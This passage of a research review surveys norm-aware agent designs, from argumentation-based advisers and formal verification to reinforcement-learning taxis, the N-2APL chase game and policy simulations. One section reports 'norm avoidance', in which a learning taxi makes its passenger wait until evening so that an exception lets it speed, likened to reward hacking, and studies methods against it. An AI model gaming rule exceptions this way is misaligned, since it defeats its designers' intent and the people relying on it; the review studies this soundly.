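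Level 2 leaves two incompatible sets of obligations. At level 3, the manufacturer's norm that registration in Norway counts as doing business there combines with a legal norm that such businesses must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection law. This creates a new argument, which raises the number of incompatible sets to three. At level 4, the law takes priority over the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and over the user because there is a danger. The speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the danger, but does not protect the user's privacy.

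Oddly, the speaker complies with a data protection law but refuses to protect privacy. This happens because the researchers listed complying with the law and protecting privacy as incompatible in the example. Without that entry, the same norms and priorities would lead the speaker to protect privacy and not report the danger.

The evidence for this version is worked examples and proofs about its formal properties. Liao and colleagues note that the number of possible extensions can grow exponentially from one level to the next. For a self-driving car, they suggest starting at level 1 and improving the recommendation until time runs out. An agent without ethical reasoning could use Jiminy as a governor, while an agent with its own ethical reasoning could consult it or hand certain decisions over to it.

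### Who sets the ranking?

In all three designs, somebody has to decide what matters most. In the first two, that is whoever writes the policy or ranks the principles. In 2018, Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to provide the values and priorities when they approved a system for sale. If a system was not critical, the user could be free to set the order.

They also acknowledged two open problems. Stakeholders may disagree about the order of the values, which might require another round of argument. The order in which stakeholders submit their norms may also matter, because a user who has seen the manufacturer's and the law's norms could write norms that exploit them.

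The 2023 version avoids a global ranking of stakeholders because they may never agree on one. Liao and colleagues compare stakeholders to sovereign countries, which international law does not rank. They also designed level 4 so that a stakeholder can't give itself priority by relying on its own disputed description of the situation. The level 4 rules improve on a fixed ranking because the priorities they set can depend on the situation and apply only if the other levels fail. But the researchers assume these rules are given, which leaves open who should have the authority to write them.

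### Does a proof show that the agent acts well?

*Formal Raising* (2026) describes Dennis and colleagues' result as a proof that an agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". If the aircraft's designer specified a policy that ranked property above people, the agent would land on the playing field to save the greenhouses, and a model checker would verify that choice too.

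The proof is still useful because it rules out programming errors that would make the agent depart from a good policy. Designers need other evidence to find out whether the policy is good. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses an "ethical Turing test", which Michael Anderson and others proposed. It compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with the choice an ethicist would make. This could expose the aircraft's bad ranking, but it covers only the dilemmas in the test, and ethicists may disagree about those. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system either.

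Recent work lets designers verify more kinds of requirement, although people still have to choose the requirements. *Formal Raising* proposes ethical verification throughout the process of "raising" an AI system, with configurable priorities and explanations of how the system resolved conflicts. It also reports that Priya and Rao developed a deontic temporal logic for requirements on behaviour over time, and used automated theorem proving to evaluate it on loan-prediction systems and COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Ghosh and Smith's method accounts for changes in the environment, and they demonstrated it with an unmanned aircraft.

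### Cases that nobody foresaw

Jiminy treats a situation as morally sensitive only if the facts match the conditions of at least one norm. If no stakeholder anticipated a danger, Jiminy does not intervene, and the agent follows its default program. Similarly, if the aircraft's policy doesn't mention hospitals' power lines, the aircraft may rate cutting one as no worse than any other damage to property.

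Liao and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that it is not unusual. People sometimes learn only afterwards that they acted immorally, and legislators amend the law when new threats appear. Stakeholders could likewise update their norms offline. This answer is reasonable for a smart home, where most mistakes are small and somebody can correct them, but weaker for an aircraft, where the first unforeseen case may kill someone.

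A general principle such as "do not endanger people" helps to some extent because it covers dangers that no specific norm mentions, but the agent still has to recognise that a plan would endanger people. In the 2026 thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz notes that designs like Jiminy often perform poorly in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. Alcaraz therefore combines Jiminy-style advisers with an agent that learns by trial and error.

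## Can a norm reasoner guide an agent that learns by trial and error?

Most of the designs so far depend on plans or descriptions of actions written in advance. These are hard to write for a taxi in real traffic, where the same action can turn out differently each time. In reinforcement learning, an agent faces a Markov decision process whose probabilities it doesn't know. It tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. From these rewards it estimates a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. Once the estimates have settled, it takes the action with the highest Q-value.

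### The trouble with a single reward

The easiest way to teach such an agent a norm is to subtract a penalty from its reward for each violation. But the Q-value then combines rewards and penalties in a single number. A value of 60 could mean a lawful trip worth 60, or a trip worth 100 minus penalties of 30 for stopping on the road and 10 for speeding. Someone inspecting the agent can't tell from this number which norm it broke or what it gained by doing so.

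The agent will also break a norm if the reward is large enough. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* points out that no fixed penalty can rule this out if rewards have no upper limit. Cancelling the reward after a violation doesn't work either, because it would make violations attractive whenever the reward is negative, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

AJAR, a framework that Benoît Alcaraz and others published in 2023, exposes part of this calculation in graphs that people can inspect. Each of its several judges is responsible for one moral value and builds a graph of arguments about what the agent has done. A judge for environmental sustainability might count low emissions in favour and high emissions against. Its score can be the share of surviving arguments that are favourable, so three for and one against gives 0.75. AJAR still merges the judges'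 scores with the task reward into one number. Alcaraz later called this merging largely arbitrary, and unsuitable for norms because it treats an obligation as a preference that the agent can trade away.

### A supervisor with a theorem prover

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues kept the norms outside the learner. Their "normative supervisor" uses defeasible deontic logic, which they chose because it is expressive but still practical to compute, and because designers can easily change the norms. The supervisor guides an agent that has already learned its task:

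1. It translates the current state and the norms into facts and rules.
2. A theorem prover works out which of the available actions are lawful.
3. The agent takes the lawful action with the highest Q-value.

In a later paper, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues aimed to handle changing values, requirements that seem to contradict each other, and situations in which no action complies.

Alcaraz identifies two weaknesses in filtering actions this way. A lawful action can lead to an unavoidable violation later, such as when a taxi turns into a street whose only exit crosses the pavement. And if every action is unlawful, the agent can't tell which would lead to the fewest violations, because it has learned only about rewards.

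Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the supervisor into training. The prover's conclusions determine when the agent is punished, and the agent learns to avoid violations as a separate objective. Neufeld reports that this works with several techniques for balancing objectives, whatever the size of the punishment. If compliance always comes first, the size doesn't affect a choice between a lawful and an unlawful action, because a punishment of 1 rules out the unlawful action just as 100 does.

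Such an agent has two Q-values for each action, one for reward and one for violations. It can choose between actions by lexicographic selection, which compares them on the most important measure first and uses the next measure only to break ties. In an example from Alcaraz's thesis, a passenger is waiting by the road, there is a parking spot nearby and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
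|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi first narrows its options to the two actions with no expected violations, then chooses 50 km/h because it has the higher reward. If each violation had instead subtracted 30 from a single reward, the taxi would have stopped on the road, because stopping would have earned 70 (100 − 30) and driving at 50 km/h only 60.

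Some researchers in this area still use penalties. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapted a technique from safe reinforcement learning so that the agent minimises penalties for violations instead of seeking rewards for compliance. Their case studies cover contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that extend over time.

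### Advisers that argue about exceptions

π-NoCCHIO, the main design in Alcaraz's thesis, combines Neufeld's two-value learner with AJAR's judging and advisers modelled on Jiminy. Each stakeholder has an avatar with arguments about when a norm applies. During training, the avatars judge the state that the agent has reached. Suppose the taxi stops on the road, which a norm forbids:

1. The taxi company's avatar argues for an exception, because taxis need to make short stops for passengers.
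2. The police avatar replies that the exception doesn't hold here, because there is a car park with free spaces within 40 metres.
3. No argument attacks the police avatar's reply, so the exception fails and the norm applies.
4. The taxi has broken the norm, so it receives a violation signal of −1.

If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can settle the matter.

π-NoCCHIO evaluates the results of actions, whereas Jiminy recommends actions in advance. Evaluating results suits uncertain environments, because the agent learns how often an action ends in a violation. The designer can remove the avatars after training, which keeps the stakeholders' arguments private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. In the basic version every norm counts equally, as in ν-BDI, but the designer can add weights or a ranking.

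Strict lexicographic selection gives up any amount of reward to avoid a tiny risk of a violation. It can also reject a good action because of a small error in the estimates. Alcaraz therefore added a tolerance, written δ (delta). Suppose the agent has three options:

| Option | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 0.2 |

A strict agent chooses A. With δ = 0.3, the agent keeps every option within 0.3 of the lowest number of violations, leaving A and C, then chooses C for its reward. However, the printed algorithm applies the tolerance separately at each decision. An agent that accepted a risk of 0.2 at ten decisions would expect two violations, so a designer who wants to limit violations over a whole journey would need to add a running count.

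### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested a strict and a tolerant agent, each driving a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi earns 100 points for taking a passenger to a building, and usually loses 1 point for each slow step and 0.5 for each fast one. It must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, but the last two norms have exceptions. It can collect a passenger from the road or, for 5 points less, from a parking spot. The agents trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes.

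| Test | What changes | Reward after training | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic version | 77 (the best lawful result is 79) | 0 |
| Taxi-B | Waiting is free before pickup, and pickup earns a bonus | 140.5 (the best lawful result) | 0 |
| Taxi-C | An operator sometimes cancels the exception to the speed limit | No figure given | The agent complied in the runs observed |
| Taxi-D, strict | A pavement square offers a short cut | No figure given | 0 |
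| Taxi-D, δ = 1 | Same as above | Higher than the strict agent's | 1 |

In Taxi-A, the agent lost two points because its clock advances only every five steps. It couldn't tell exactly when the morning would end, so it took an unnecessary step back.

These results show that the agents can learn the task and the exceptions together, at least on a small grid. But both agents use π-NoCCHIO, so we can't tell from these tests whether it works better than a simple penalty or Neufeld's earlier supervisor.

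### Mining the advisers' arguments

Somebody also has to supply the avatars' arguments. A manufacturer could pay experts to write them, but an ordinary user may lack the time or skill. Alcaraz's thesis therefore presents ARIA, an algorithm that learns arguments from records of past situations and the decisions people made in them. ARIA starts with a graph that contains only the decision, then searches for a better graph by changing one attack at a time. It ranks graphs by how few wrong predictions they make and breaks ties by choosing the graph with fewer attacks. ARIA finds only the reasons for and against applying a norm, so another method has to identify the norm first.

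On six standard datasets, ARIA's average accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. The lead comes entirely from one heart disease dataset. On the other five, ARIA averaged 93.9% and the support vector machine 95.9%, so ARIA trades some accuracy for a graph that people can read.

The six datasets cover votes, medical diagnoses, flowers and wine, none of which resemble norms. A closer test used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. ARIA's graph correctly predicted 98.4% of the test answers. In one scenario, it supports sparing two people who crossed legally over five who crossed illegally. An avatar built from such data would have the same priority, even if its designer disagreed.

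### Agents that create their own exceptions

The agent achieved its perfect score in Taxi-B through an unwelcome strategy of making its passenger wait until evening. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may speed. The agent's score implies that it lost 4.5 points on the ride, which corresponds to nine fast steps. Nine slow steps would have lost it 9 points, so waiting saved 4.5 points without a violation.

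Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. It resembles reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted, but here the agent exploits the exceptions to a norm. The definition concerns an agent that acts against a norm while an exception is in force. This is norm avoidance unless one of two excuses applies:

1. Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent can't reach its goal in a way that complies with the norm.
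2. The exception arose while the agent was pursuing a goal by fully compliant means, and the agent had no compliant way to reach that goal without causing the exception.

(As printed, the definition requires both excuses at once. This would condemn a car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road, which the thesis treats as correct.)

Suppose a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to pick up extra passengers, then speeds to make up the time. The first excuse fails because the tram made itself late. The second excuse fails because the tram could have left on time and reached its destination without speeding.

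To prevent this, Alcaraz gave the agent further Q-values for exceptions, compliance and goals. The agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The thesis compares three orders of priority:

- *Lex* first minimises violations, then minimises breaches of norms whose exceptions the agent caused, and then maximises reward.
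- *Lex-C* adds two steps before reward: reach as many goals as possible, then comply as far as possible even with norms that have an exception.
- *Lex-O* works like Lex-C, but excuses an exception that the agent caused while lawfully pursuing another goal.

Alcaraz tested them on six small problems, along with an agent that only maximises reward. The table shows which agents behaved as desired:

| Problem | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
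|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only road | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A smart-grid agent may buy extra energy only if it uses less than its best amount from a shared pool | Use the best amount and buy none | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same agent uses less in order to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
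| A tram could wait for extra passengers, then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tram is at a very busy stop | Wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails the detour problem because the agent did not cause the obstacle, so nothing stops it from taking the quicker route over the pavement. Lex-C fails the sharing problem because it treats the agent as responsible for an exception that came from helping its neighbours.

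Lex-O's perfect score is encouraging but weak evidence. Each problem has only a few states and no chance events, and Alcaraz built the problems around the same factors that the methods track. The reward-only agent ignores norms, so the comparison doesn't show how much the methods improve on an agent that already avoids violations. Alcaraz also did not test the methods on the earlier example of the taxi that waited for the evening. Lex-C and Lex-O need the designer to mark which states are goals, and none of the methods covers agents that create exceptions for each other. Alcaraz acknowledges that no existing method guarantees an agent free of norm avoidance.

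### Compared with hand-written plans

A learning agent spares its designer much of the work that a BDI agent requires, such as writing a plan for each goal and listing the effects of each action. It also accounts for chance and distant consequences. If turning into a street usually leads to a violation three steps later, the turn's Q-value for violations will reflect this. ν-BDI, by contrast, accounts for consequences only up to the end of a library plan.

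The designer gives up guarantees in return. Dennis and colleagues could prove that their BDI agent follows its ethical policy. Alcaraz supports π-NoCCHIO with test runs but gives no comparable proof. Lexicographic selection would minimise expected violations if the Q-values were exact, but they are estimates, and they are least reliable in situations the agent rarely met in training. The thesis also reviews a method by Makarova and Abbas that offers stronger guarantees. Their method has to learn the probability of every transition between states, which is impractical in large environments, and it doesn't handle conflicts between norms.

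Learning by trial and error also involves breaking norms. The taxi chose at least 10% of its training actions at random, which is harmless on a grid but would be unacceptable on a street. Such an agent therefore needs to train in a simulator that resembles the place where it will work.

New norms are harder to add as well. Winikoff and colleagues' commuter needs only a new goal-plan tree and a few links. A π-NoCCHIO agent has to train again, because it has never learned what the new norm requires. After training, an operator can only switch on or off the norms the agent already knows. Neufeld and colleagues' original supervisor is more flexible, because it checks a separate list of norms that people can change without retraining the agent.

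## How well have these architectures worked in simulations and in use?

Researchers have tested most norm-aware agents in settings about as small as the 100-square grid used for the taxis that learned by trial and error. BOID, NoA, N-2APL, n-BDI, ν-BDI and EMIL-A supplied many of the field's ideas. The table arranges these six designs and some others by the most demanding test in their main papers.

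| Test | What it can establish | Main designs | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | The agent reasons as intended in a chosen case | BOID, NoA | Goal-plan trees |
| Formal proof | A property holds in every case that fits the assumptions | – | Defeasible deontic logic, Jiminy |
| Synthetic experiment | How behaviour or computing time varies over many artificial cases | n-BDI, ν-BDI | PAVE, the penalty planner, π-NoCCHIO |
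| Social simulation | What happens when many agents influence each other | EMIL-A | – |
| Prototype with people or hardware | Whether people or machines can work with the agents | N-2APL | – |
| Deployed system | How well the agents perform in everyday use | – | – |

Two of the six main designs are supported by worked examples, two by synthetic experiments, one by social simulations and one by a prototype with human players. None of their main papers describes a system in everyday use, though a company could be running one without publishing anything about it. Road traffic is a popular example in this research, but Tummala and Inclezan's car and Alcaraz's taxi drove only in simulations.

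The rows are ordered by how close each test comes to real use, not by how certain its result is. The proof about N-2APL's scheduler covers every set of plans that meets its assumptions, which no number of test runs could do. But the proof can't show that those assumptions are realistic. One of them is that an agent knows in advance how long each plan will take.

BDI agents without norms have come closer to practical use. In 1990, Georgeff and Ingrand described a BDI system with 100 plans and more than 1,000 facts for detecting faults in the reaction control system of the space shuttle Discovery. *BDI agents in social simulations*, a 2016 survey by Adam and Gaudou, reports that Heinze and others modelled the crews of early-warning aircraft as BDI agents to advise the Australian Defence Force on tactics for maritime patrols. Since the BDI approach can handle large technical problems, it is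 unlikely to be the only thing holding norm-aware agents back.

### N-2APL in a chase game

N-2APL existed only on paper until Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, produced what they believed was its first implementation. They connected it to 2OPL, a language for programming the "organisation" that monitors agents and imposes sanctions. The agents and the organisation communicate through a tuple space, a shared store in which programs post facts for others to read:

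1. The agents post the results of their actions, such as a new position.
2. When the facts meet a norm's condition, the organisation posts an obligation or prohibition addressed to a particular agent.
3. The store notifies that agent. If the norm is an obligation, the agent adds it to its goals and reschedules its plans.
4. If the agent misses the deadline, the organisation posts the sanction.

Researchers tried the framework on GeoSense, a game that people normally play outdoors with smartphones. Pursuers search for a virtual truck that carries radioactive waste and does not appear on their map. They take readings between 0 and 100, which are higher near the truck. A coordinator directs them by placing virtual coins on the map. The truck can drop some of its waste to mislead the pursuers.

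GeoSense's rules were part of the server's code, where agents could not read them, so the researchers rewrote them as norms. For example, a pursuer must take a reading at a coin within 15 seconds or lose 300 points, and the truck must stay out of certain areas or lose 500 points.

The truck's program has two goals: to reach position (2,2) within two minutes and to drop part of its load within one minute. It ranks reaching (2,2) above avoiding the 500-point sanction, and avoiding the sanction above dropping the load. The truck therefore enters a forbidden area if that is the only way to reach (2,2), but not to drop its load.

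Dybalova and colleagues show that an N-2APL agent can knowingly violate a norm in a running program, not just in a definition. However, the programmer chose the ranking that produces this behaviour, and they report no scores or comparisons with other agents. This version used only software players, and the researchers left human players to future work.

The example also shows how much a plan's estimated duration matters. The truck's program allows a minute for any move, however short. The scheduler drops plans that are estimated to finish late, so a pursuer with the same estimate would drop every request to reach a coin within 15 seconds, even if the coin were in the next square.

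### Teams of people and agents

In *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, Dybalova (2017) extended the framework to teams that include people and added group norms, which oblige a whole team to do something. One member, the responsible agent, divides the task into individual obligations and decides how the team will share the sanction if it fails.

Dybalova's 2014 poster, *Programming norm-aware multi-agent systems with group norms*, gives an example in which a coordinator must have its team collect an object within 120 seconds. Two team members receive individual obligations, and those who fail share a sanction of up to 1,000 points. A member who fails alone loses all 1,000 points, while if both fail and the split is even, each loses 500.

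When the sanction is shared this way, two agents may both break the norm because each expects the other to. Suppose each agent has another task worth 700 points and can't do both that task and what the norm requires. An agent that expects its partner to comply would lose 1,000 points by breaking the norm, so it complies too. If it expects its partner to break the norm, it would lose only 500, so it does the other task. The agents in the prototype avoid this problem because they always assume they will bear the full sanction. Dybalova chose this setting so that the agents' intentions would not confuse the human players.

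Dybalova ran the evaluation in Colored Trails, an existing computer game for studying how people and agents interact. The human players could read the norms in English. Two studies used mixed teams, with a human coordinator in some games and a software one in others, and the players answered a questionnaire. Dybalova concluded that norms can coordinate such teams and adjust how freely each member can choose its actions.

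These studies are the most realistic test of any of the six main designs, because the agents had to work with people who could behave in ways the programmer had not planned. They tested whether norms are a workable way to coordinate a team, but not whether an agent makes better decisions by weighing norms. Testing that would require a comparison with agents that simply obey or ignore norms. Losing points in a game may also influence people less than a real fine.

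Building the prototype exposed problems that the original definitions had not revealed:

- *Missed messages.* The first tuple space often failed to notify agents of new facts, which noticeably affected the games. Dybalova replaced it with another product.
- *Late subtasks.* The responsible agent needs time to divide up a group obligation, so individual deadlines that count from a later start would run past the group's deadline. The programmer had to adjust them by hand.
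- *Unforeseen violations.* An agent may start a plan without realising that the plan will end in a forbidden state. Dybalova traces this difficulty to N-2APL itself.

The last problem is the most serious for a norm-aware agent. In theory, N-2APL avoids it by requiring the programmer to list the effects of every action. But in a game with moving players, an action's effects may depend on where everyone is when the agent acts.

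### Why social simulations usually have simpler agents

A social simulation models a population as many interacting agents, usually to explain a social pattern or predict the effects of a change. Adam and Gaudou, who argue for using BDI agents more widely, found that modellers usually prefer simple agents that react to their surroundings by fixed rules. Norm-aware agents seem well suited to social simulation, though, because norms influence much of what people do.

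One reason modellers use simple agents is that they often care about the population rather than its individual members. In a well-known model of panic by Helbing and others, people are particles that push and attract each other, and this is enough to study how a crowd leaves a smoke-filled room. Simple agents also make results easier to interpret. The political scientist Robert Axelrod defended this approach with the slogan "Keep It Simple, Stupid". Researchers can trace a surprising result more easily to a few simple assumptions than to hundreds of beliefs and plans.

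BDI agents also need data that are hard to get. A census records people's ages and incomes, but not what they believe or intend. The third obstacle is computing time. When Hindriks and others used BDI agents to control characters in the video game Unreal Tournament, performance worsened as the number of agents grew.

Adam and Gaudou reply that modellers can get information about beliefs and goals by asking people, who tend to explain their actions in those terms. In MAELIA, a project on managing water resources, researchers interviewed farmers about how they choose their crops. Others have recorded how people behave in virtual reality, or relied on psychological theories where they had no data. But if there is neither data nor a theory about how people decide, Adam and Gaudou agree that BDI is the wrong choice.

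They expect faster computers to remove the problem of computing time eventually. For now, they recommend BDI agents for smaller simulations, and they acknowledge that spreading a large one over many computers is a difficult problem in itself. Their survey rates the value of BDI agents by the purpose of the simulation:

| Purpose | Value of BDI agents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training people, or performing a task as people do | High | The agents must behave like individual people |
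| Prediction | Medium | Realistic behaviour helps, but needs detailed data |
| Entertainment | Medium | Characters are more believable, but scripts are faster |
| Education | Medium | A virtual tutor can explain its reasons, but other characters can be simple |
| Proving or discovering a general principle | Low | Simple models are easier to understand |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement of published examples, not on an experiment. The ratings are consistent with 1998 work by Carley and others, which compared models of organisations whose agents varied in complexity. Simpler agents were better for predicting the behaviour of a whole organisation, but complex ones were needed to predict the behaviour of individuals and small groups.

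An agent that reasons about norms needs more data and computation than an ordinary BDI agent. EMIL-I-A's simulations, with 100 agents in one case and 50 in the other, are small for population research. In *A Normative Agent-based Model for Sharing Data*, Deljoo, van Engers and colleagues consider EMIL one of the most elaborate normative architectures and warn that this makes it hard to apply to real scenarios.

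### Testing policies on artificial people

Simple agents are less suited to predicting how people will respond to a new rule. Adam and Gaudou give the example of a city that makes fuel-efficient public transport cheaper to reduce carbon emissions. Residents may use the money they save to buy flights, so total emissions do not fall. A model in which people only choose between the car and the bus could not predict this.

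During the COVID-19 crisis, Frank Dignum and others built a simulation called ASSOCC to help policymakers compare measures. Its agents decide what to do based on their needs. The researchers used it to study, among other things, testing strategies and the influence of culture on managing the pandemic. ASSOCC is one of the most practical uses of simulated norms so far, but its agents are not norm-aware in the full sense. Winikoff and colleagues point out that it has to be redesigned for each new norm. This is a serious drawback in a crisis, when governments may change the rules every few weeks.

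Christian Kammler, who worked on ASSOCC, developed an alternative in a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* (2025). The thesis represents each norm as a separate object, which a policymaker could in principle change while the simulation is running. Agents in its Perspective-Based Agent Deliberation Architecture (PBADA) interpret a norm according to their own needs and values, and can obey, violate or circumvent it. For example, if a city limited the number of guests inside restaurants, one owner might turn people away, another might ignore the limit, and a third might put tables on the pavement.

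A PBADA agent adjusts how much it deliberates to the situation:

1. If its usual action is possible and no norm has altered it, the agent acts out of habit.
2. If the usual action is unavailable, it looks for an alternative.
3. If the norms have changed, it deliberates most thoroughly, working out what the change means for it.
4. If the whole situation is new, it uses a separate form of complex deliberation.

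This could reduce computing time considerably, because most people's days are largely routine. The reduction would be smallest just after a policy changes, when every affected agent has to reconsider at once.

Kammler tested the design in a simulation of restaurant owners and their guests, with 20 repetitions. In the first scenario the norm is inactive, in the second the agents can only obey it, and in the third they respond in different ways. The simulation tracks how well the guests satisfy their needs, how many guests each restaurant turns away and how much capital the owners have. Comparing the second and third scenarios shows how much a prediction could change if people do not simply obey. Researchers would need to compare the model with observations of real restaurants to find out whether people would respond like the agents.

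N-2APL and several other designs already allowed agents to violate norms, so the thesis overstates its difference on this point when it says earlier work had not addressed the idea that norms do more than restrict behaviour. Its addition of circumvention is more distinctive. Alcaraz tried to stop learning agents from exploiting the exceptions to a norm, because an operator does not want its own taxi to do this. A policymaker, however, wants simulated agents to find loopholes, because this can expose a badly written rule before it takes effect.

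Policymakers also have to be able to use the simulation. Kammler held a focus group and outlined a tool for writing norms, adding them to a simulation and monitoring their effects. Kammler describes this part of the thesis as preliminary.

### Sharing data under the GDPR

Contracts and regulations are another promising application, because their norms are already written down. Deljoo and colleagues designed an agent called N-BDI* for digital marketplaces in which organisations share data. Like n-BDI, which inspired it, N-BDI* extends the basic BDI agent. It represents norms in a format based on earlier work on electronic contracts. One of the researchers worked at Air France-KLM, and KLM was a research partner.

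They give the example of hospitals that share patient data with outside analysts. The scenario involves an agent that holds the data, an agent that supplies an algorithm for analysing them, and a trusted third party:

1. A patient consents to the use of personal data for a specific purpose.
2. The data holder checks the request against the patient's consent and the GDPR.
3. If the request is acceptable, the data holder sends the data to the third party.
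4. The algorithm's owner sends the algorithm to the third party.
5. The third party runs the algorithm on the data and sends back only the result.

This arrangement protects both sides, because the analyst never receives the patients' data and the hospital never receives the algorithm.

N-BDI* estimates the cost of each plan and its risk of violating a norm. It discards plans that are too costly or too risky, then chooses the remaining plan with the highest expected utility. The published procedure for selecting a plan calculates the risk but never uses it, so a programmer would have to add the step that discards risky plans. This version of the agent also can't deliberately break a norm for a good reason. This restriction is sensible for routine requests for medical data, but it would prevent the agent from releasing a record in an emergency the rules did not foresee.

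Deljoo and colleagues wrote a preliminary implementation in Jadex, a BDI platform for Java. In the published excerpt, the data holder approves a request if an earlier check has returned the word "allowed". The excerpt does not show how the program decides whether a purpose is legitimate, which is the hardest part of applying the GDPR. The 2018 paper contains a worked example and some code but no performance results. The researchers planned to compare N-BDI* with ordinary BDI agents in later experiments.

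### What stands in the way of wider use

People still write most of the norms by hand. Even in GeoSense, where a complete set of rules already existed as code, the researchers had to rewrite them in a form that agents could use. Winikoff and colleagues believe a program could generate most of an agent's norm-related code from its goal-plan trees. The program could also find the points where a plan might violate a norm, but only if somebody described the effects of every action, and they doubt this would be worth the effort. The strongest evidence that agents can do without hand-written norms comes from methods that learn norms from behaviour or past decisions. But these methods can mistake a habit for a norm, so a person would still need to check the results.

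Somebody also has to supply the numbers that agents depend on. ν-BDI assumes that utilities are known, and N-2APL needs a priority for every goal and sanction. The goal-plan method of Winikoff and colleagues can work with preferences alone, although their commuter program still uses numbers for costs. Interviews like those with the farmers in MAELIA could provide more realistic preferences for simulated people. They would be less useful for a hospital robot, whose priorities should reflect what the hospital and its patients are entitled to, not just what the staff usually do.

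Many designs require changes to the software that runs the agent. To implement N-2APL, Dybalova and colleagues had to alter 2APL's parser, the agent's stored state, the procedure for choosing plans and the way plans run. Anyone who wants to use N-2APL therefore depends on a research team to maintain a separate version of the language. The goal-plan method works in unmodified Jason, which is good evidence that such changes are avoidable. The method would be easier to implement on two other platforms. An extension of SARL lets a programmer give each plan a score between 0 and 1, and the agent selects the plan with the highest score. JACK lets a special plan choose among the others. But Winikoff and colleagues have only described how their method would work on these platforms.

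It is harder to judge whether norm-aware agents are fast enough. The penalty planner took up to 18.6 seconds to plan a short car journey, which is too slow for a decision in traffic. But ν-BDI's designers found its computing time acceptable, and N-2APL agents took part in a game whose clock advanced every second. These results come from different tasks and small numbers of agents. Winikoff and colleagues have not measured how much computation their method needs.

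All of these problems are harder to assess because there is no shared benchmark. n-BDI uses a burning building as its scenario, ν-BDI a flood, PBADA restaurants and the goal-plan method a commuter, so nobody can tell from the published results which agent would do best on the same task. Winikoff and colleagues compare the features of eight approaches, but not their performance.

Direct comparisons are possible, however. Tummala and Inclezan ran their planner and its predecessor on the same scenarios. Colored Trails is already a common setting for research on people and agents. The COVID-19 project compared its model with those of other teams, in work that Kammler co-wrote. A benchmark for norm-aware agents could give every design the same norms, goals and time limits, then add a norm that the programmers had not seen. It would also need some cases in which breaking a norm is agreed beforehand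 to be the right decision. Otherwise, an agent that always obeyed would get the highest score.
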